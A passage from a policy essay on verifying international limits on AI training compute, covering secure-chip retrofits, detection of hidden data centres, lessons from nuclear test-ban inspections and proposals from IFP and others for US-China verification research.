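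A retrofit started in January 2027 could be ready by 2030 if it took no more than three years. Some accelerators with built-in guarantee processors might also be on sale by then. The Prover could do its declared training runs on those chips and keep its older ones under inspection, so the agreement could take effect before every chip had been replaced.

A target of 2032 leaves time for a retrofit even if it takes the full four years. Replacing the chips would meet the target only if it took five years or less, which is towards the faster end of the estimate. Governments that take METR's date seriously should therefore start retrofit research by January 2028, or sooner if they want time to test the retrofit.

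Starting research early is safer because nobody can tell in advance which forecast is right, and years lost to a late start can't be recovered. Researchers can still stop if the need recedes. If the need won't arise until 2040, waiting has advantages, because designers could work with the chips and training methods of the 2030s and fewer prototypes would become obsolete.

### What governments could do without the hardware

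Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that could start before secure chips are ready. It would be much stricter than the example treaty, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would gather their chips in monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equally powerful chips, outside these sites. At the rate assumed for the example run, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Meanwhile, the states would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that they could later permit more work with fewer inspections.

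If inspectors couldn't establish what some chips were doing, operators could switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable as a last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place. Checking that chips are off is also easier than checking what kind of work they are doing, since it only takes a power meter.

These methods weaken the claim that an agreement has to wait for new hardware. They also show what the hardware might save. Suppose a state has to leave 100,000 chips off for a year. At $30,000 each, the chips cost $3 billion, so if they are useful for five years, the idle year wastes about $600 million. A $100 million research programme would be worth its cost if it had at least a one-in-six chance of preventing that loss. This leaves out the cost of making and installing the equipment, but it also leaves out the value of the work the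 chips could have done.

IFP warns that without better verification, "pacing" AI development could turn into pausing it. Governments would have to choose between large-scale inspections, which expose secrets, and shutdowns, which also stop harmless work. A government facing that choice might refuse any agreement.

An early start would also give both sides time to attack the equipment before they relied on it. IFP proposes a contest in which teams run AI work on small clusters, sign mock agreements and install their own verification systems. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that proved another had cheated. Finding a flaw in the contest would delay a system's designers somewhat, but the same flaw could let a state hide months of training if it remained when a treaty came into force.

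Another reason to start early is that a few companies currently make almost all of the specialised parts. TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Ansari thinks the time left to use this concentration is running out and may be only about as long as the hardware takes to develop. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to become less concentrated in the coming years. If Ansari is right, a late start could mean negotiating with many more manufacturers.

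### Chips and rules may change

Researchers could also start too early and build something that becomes outdated. An interlock designed for one generation's network might be too slow for the next, and a compute graph designed for today's training programs might not describe later ones.

Petrie and Aarne recommend making the parts reusable, so that engineers could adapt a network card's circuits, code and algorithms for a processor elsewhere in the server. They also recommend changing course if an approach fails, for example by keeping the enclosure and guarantee processor but using automatic classification instead of compute graphs. This protects part of the investment, but not the checks designed for a rule that is no longer wanted.

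The rule itself could stop serving its purpose. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that developers can now add capabilities by letting a finished model do more computing each time it answers a question. A training threshold doesn't cover that computing. Guarantee processors with updatable software could count it, but the two governments would have to agree on a new limit.

### Hidden clusters and falling thresholds

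Secure chips that only report their work don't reveal clusters that the Prover never declared. The Verifier has to find those clusters from the outside, and how hard that is depends heavily on their size. The table assumes the same rate as the example run and about one kilowatt per H100, including the rest of its server.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
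|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual for such a small building | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 290 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 7.9 years | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit for detecting data centres by satellite at about 10 MW. They rely on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below. One of the missed sites used 3.2 MW, slightly more than the 2,900 chips in the example run would use. A state that deliberately hid a cluster might be able to hide a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters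 of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Sales records help but leave gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is enough for about 345 clusters of the size in the example. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary companies, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of what a state could hide.

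The problem gets worse if the states have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computing required for a dangerous model halves every year. After 3.7 years, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would have to fall to about 8 × 10²³, and 220 H100s could reach it in 100 days. After 7.9 years, it would have to fall to about 4 × 10²², and 12 H100s could reach it in the same time. The states could then finish replacing every declared chip and still face violations too small for satellites to find. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computing required, so they also propose restricting some AI research.

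How serious this is depends on the starting threshold. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set strict limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

Hidden clusters are a reason to start tracking new chips early, because each year of untracked production adds to the number that inspectors later have to find. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, only the existing stock can remain hidden. The threat from hidden clusters isn't clearly a reason to move all research money from secure chips to detection. Koopmanschap and Barten say progress on detection may be harder, so they want work on both to continue.

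### Three inspections or seven

Even with excellent equipment, governments must decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven.

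Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. Inspectors could use visits to spy as well as to check. The gap between three and seven wasn't the only obstacle, because the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections.

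Uncertainty also helped opponents of a nuclear test ban. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This would have been difficult to do in secret, but opponents could assume the most favourable conditions for the cheat and conclude that no ban was verifiable. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about disguised workloads, since researchers will always be able to describe a disguise that nobody has tested.

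Daley expects better monitoring of AI to make part of the problem worse. Suppose the Verifier receives hourly reports of how many chips are busy. Over a year, it could learn how often a laboratory starts new experiments and how reliable its chips are. Better AI tools might later extract more from the same records. A Prover that feared this would provide less data. The Verifier would then doubt the Prover's compliance more, and the Verifier's domestic critics would demand more access, which would increase the Prover's fear of spying.

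The comparison with nuclear testing supports only part of this argument. In 1963, the inspections mattered because seismographs left some tremors unexplained. Better instruments would have left fewer tremors to investigate on site, and so less to argue about. The history therefore doesn't show that technical research is pointless when the disagreement is political.

Verification is also harder for AI. A network tap has to sit inside the rival's data centre, whereas a seismograph can detect an explosion from another country. The computing needed for a given AI capability falls over time, while an underground explosion of a given size produces much the same shock decades later. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could win. A state that expects a lasting lead in AI has less reason to accept limits, however good the monitoring is.

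The later history of test bans is more encouraging. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing verification methods before governments reached a political agreement, and those methods became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI researchers probably don't have two decades, so Daley recommends short rounds of joint tests that measure both what a system detects and what it leaks. The two sides would agree beforehand on which attacks to try, then publish at least an outline of the remaining uncertainty. Critics who still objected would have to explain why the measured risk was too high.

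Daley also wants monitoring to give a warning during a training run. Once somebody has trained and copied a model, proof of a violation comes too late to prevent it. Equipment that reports continuously therefore suits this purpose better than checks that begin when training ends, but it has to be in place before the run starts.

### Who is building it and who is asking for it

The British agency ARIA commissioned the flexHEG reports, and small companies such as Amodo and Lucid Computing are doing much of the practical work. Amodo dates the field to a 2020 paper by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks, published a month before GPT-3 was released. Six years later, nobody has a mandate to make sure the equipment is ready on time, according to IFP.

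IFP compares verification to the odometer, which helped the used-car market by letting sellers prove how far a car had travelled. AI developers might pay for similar proof of how they trained a model. But public safety benefits many people who don't pay for it, which is one reason IFP wants public support for the research. The comparison also omits the risk that a government might tamper with the verification hardware, which matters for treaties but is rarely a concern for car buyers.

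In its August 2026 report, IFP recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI industry jointly lead a consortium to develop the technology. Its main proposals are:

- shared clusters on which researchers can test and break verification equipment
- prizes for well-defined problems, such as recognising a workload from power readings
- the contest with mock agreements
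- a data centre that is verifiable throughout, with intelligence agencies trying to defeat its protections
- research programmes at the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation

IFP cites Project Vela, in which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test-ban treaty. IFP also recommends that US intelligence agencies get better at finding foreign data centres, partly because governments may want an agreement before the hardware is ready. These recommendations have not been funded.

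In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter doesn't explain in detail why automating AI development would be dangerous or what the tools should do. IFP doesn't think present evidence justifies slowing AI research, but it supports preparing the means to do so. Amodo says developers of these tools still need to know which claims companies and governments most want to verify.

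China and the United States have also announced talks on AI, but neither announcement commits them to inspecting each other's chips. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. In September, the US side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

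Researchers disagree about what the talks should attempt. IFP wants the two governments to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a more modest exchange about new threats and ways to test models for dangerous capabilities, with unofficial meetings for less sensitive subjects. The Center for American Progress argued before the September meeting that time is the scarcest resource for controlling AI and that the two countries could help create more of it. The modest approach is easier to begin, but it wouldn't produce a guarantee processor or a trusted cluster.

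In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues set out three approaches that could complement each other: verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, and they discuss how the two countries could carry out research that both would trust. This matters for the schedule because one country might need years to inspect equipment that the other had developed alone before accepting it.

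Joint research could begin before the governments agree on any limits. Daley suggests parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Engineers could run the first tests with public models on older chips, so neither country would expose its most valuable secrets.
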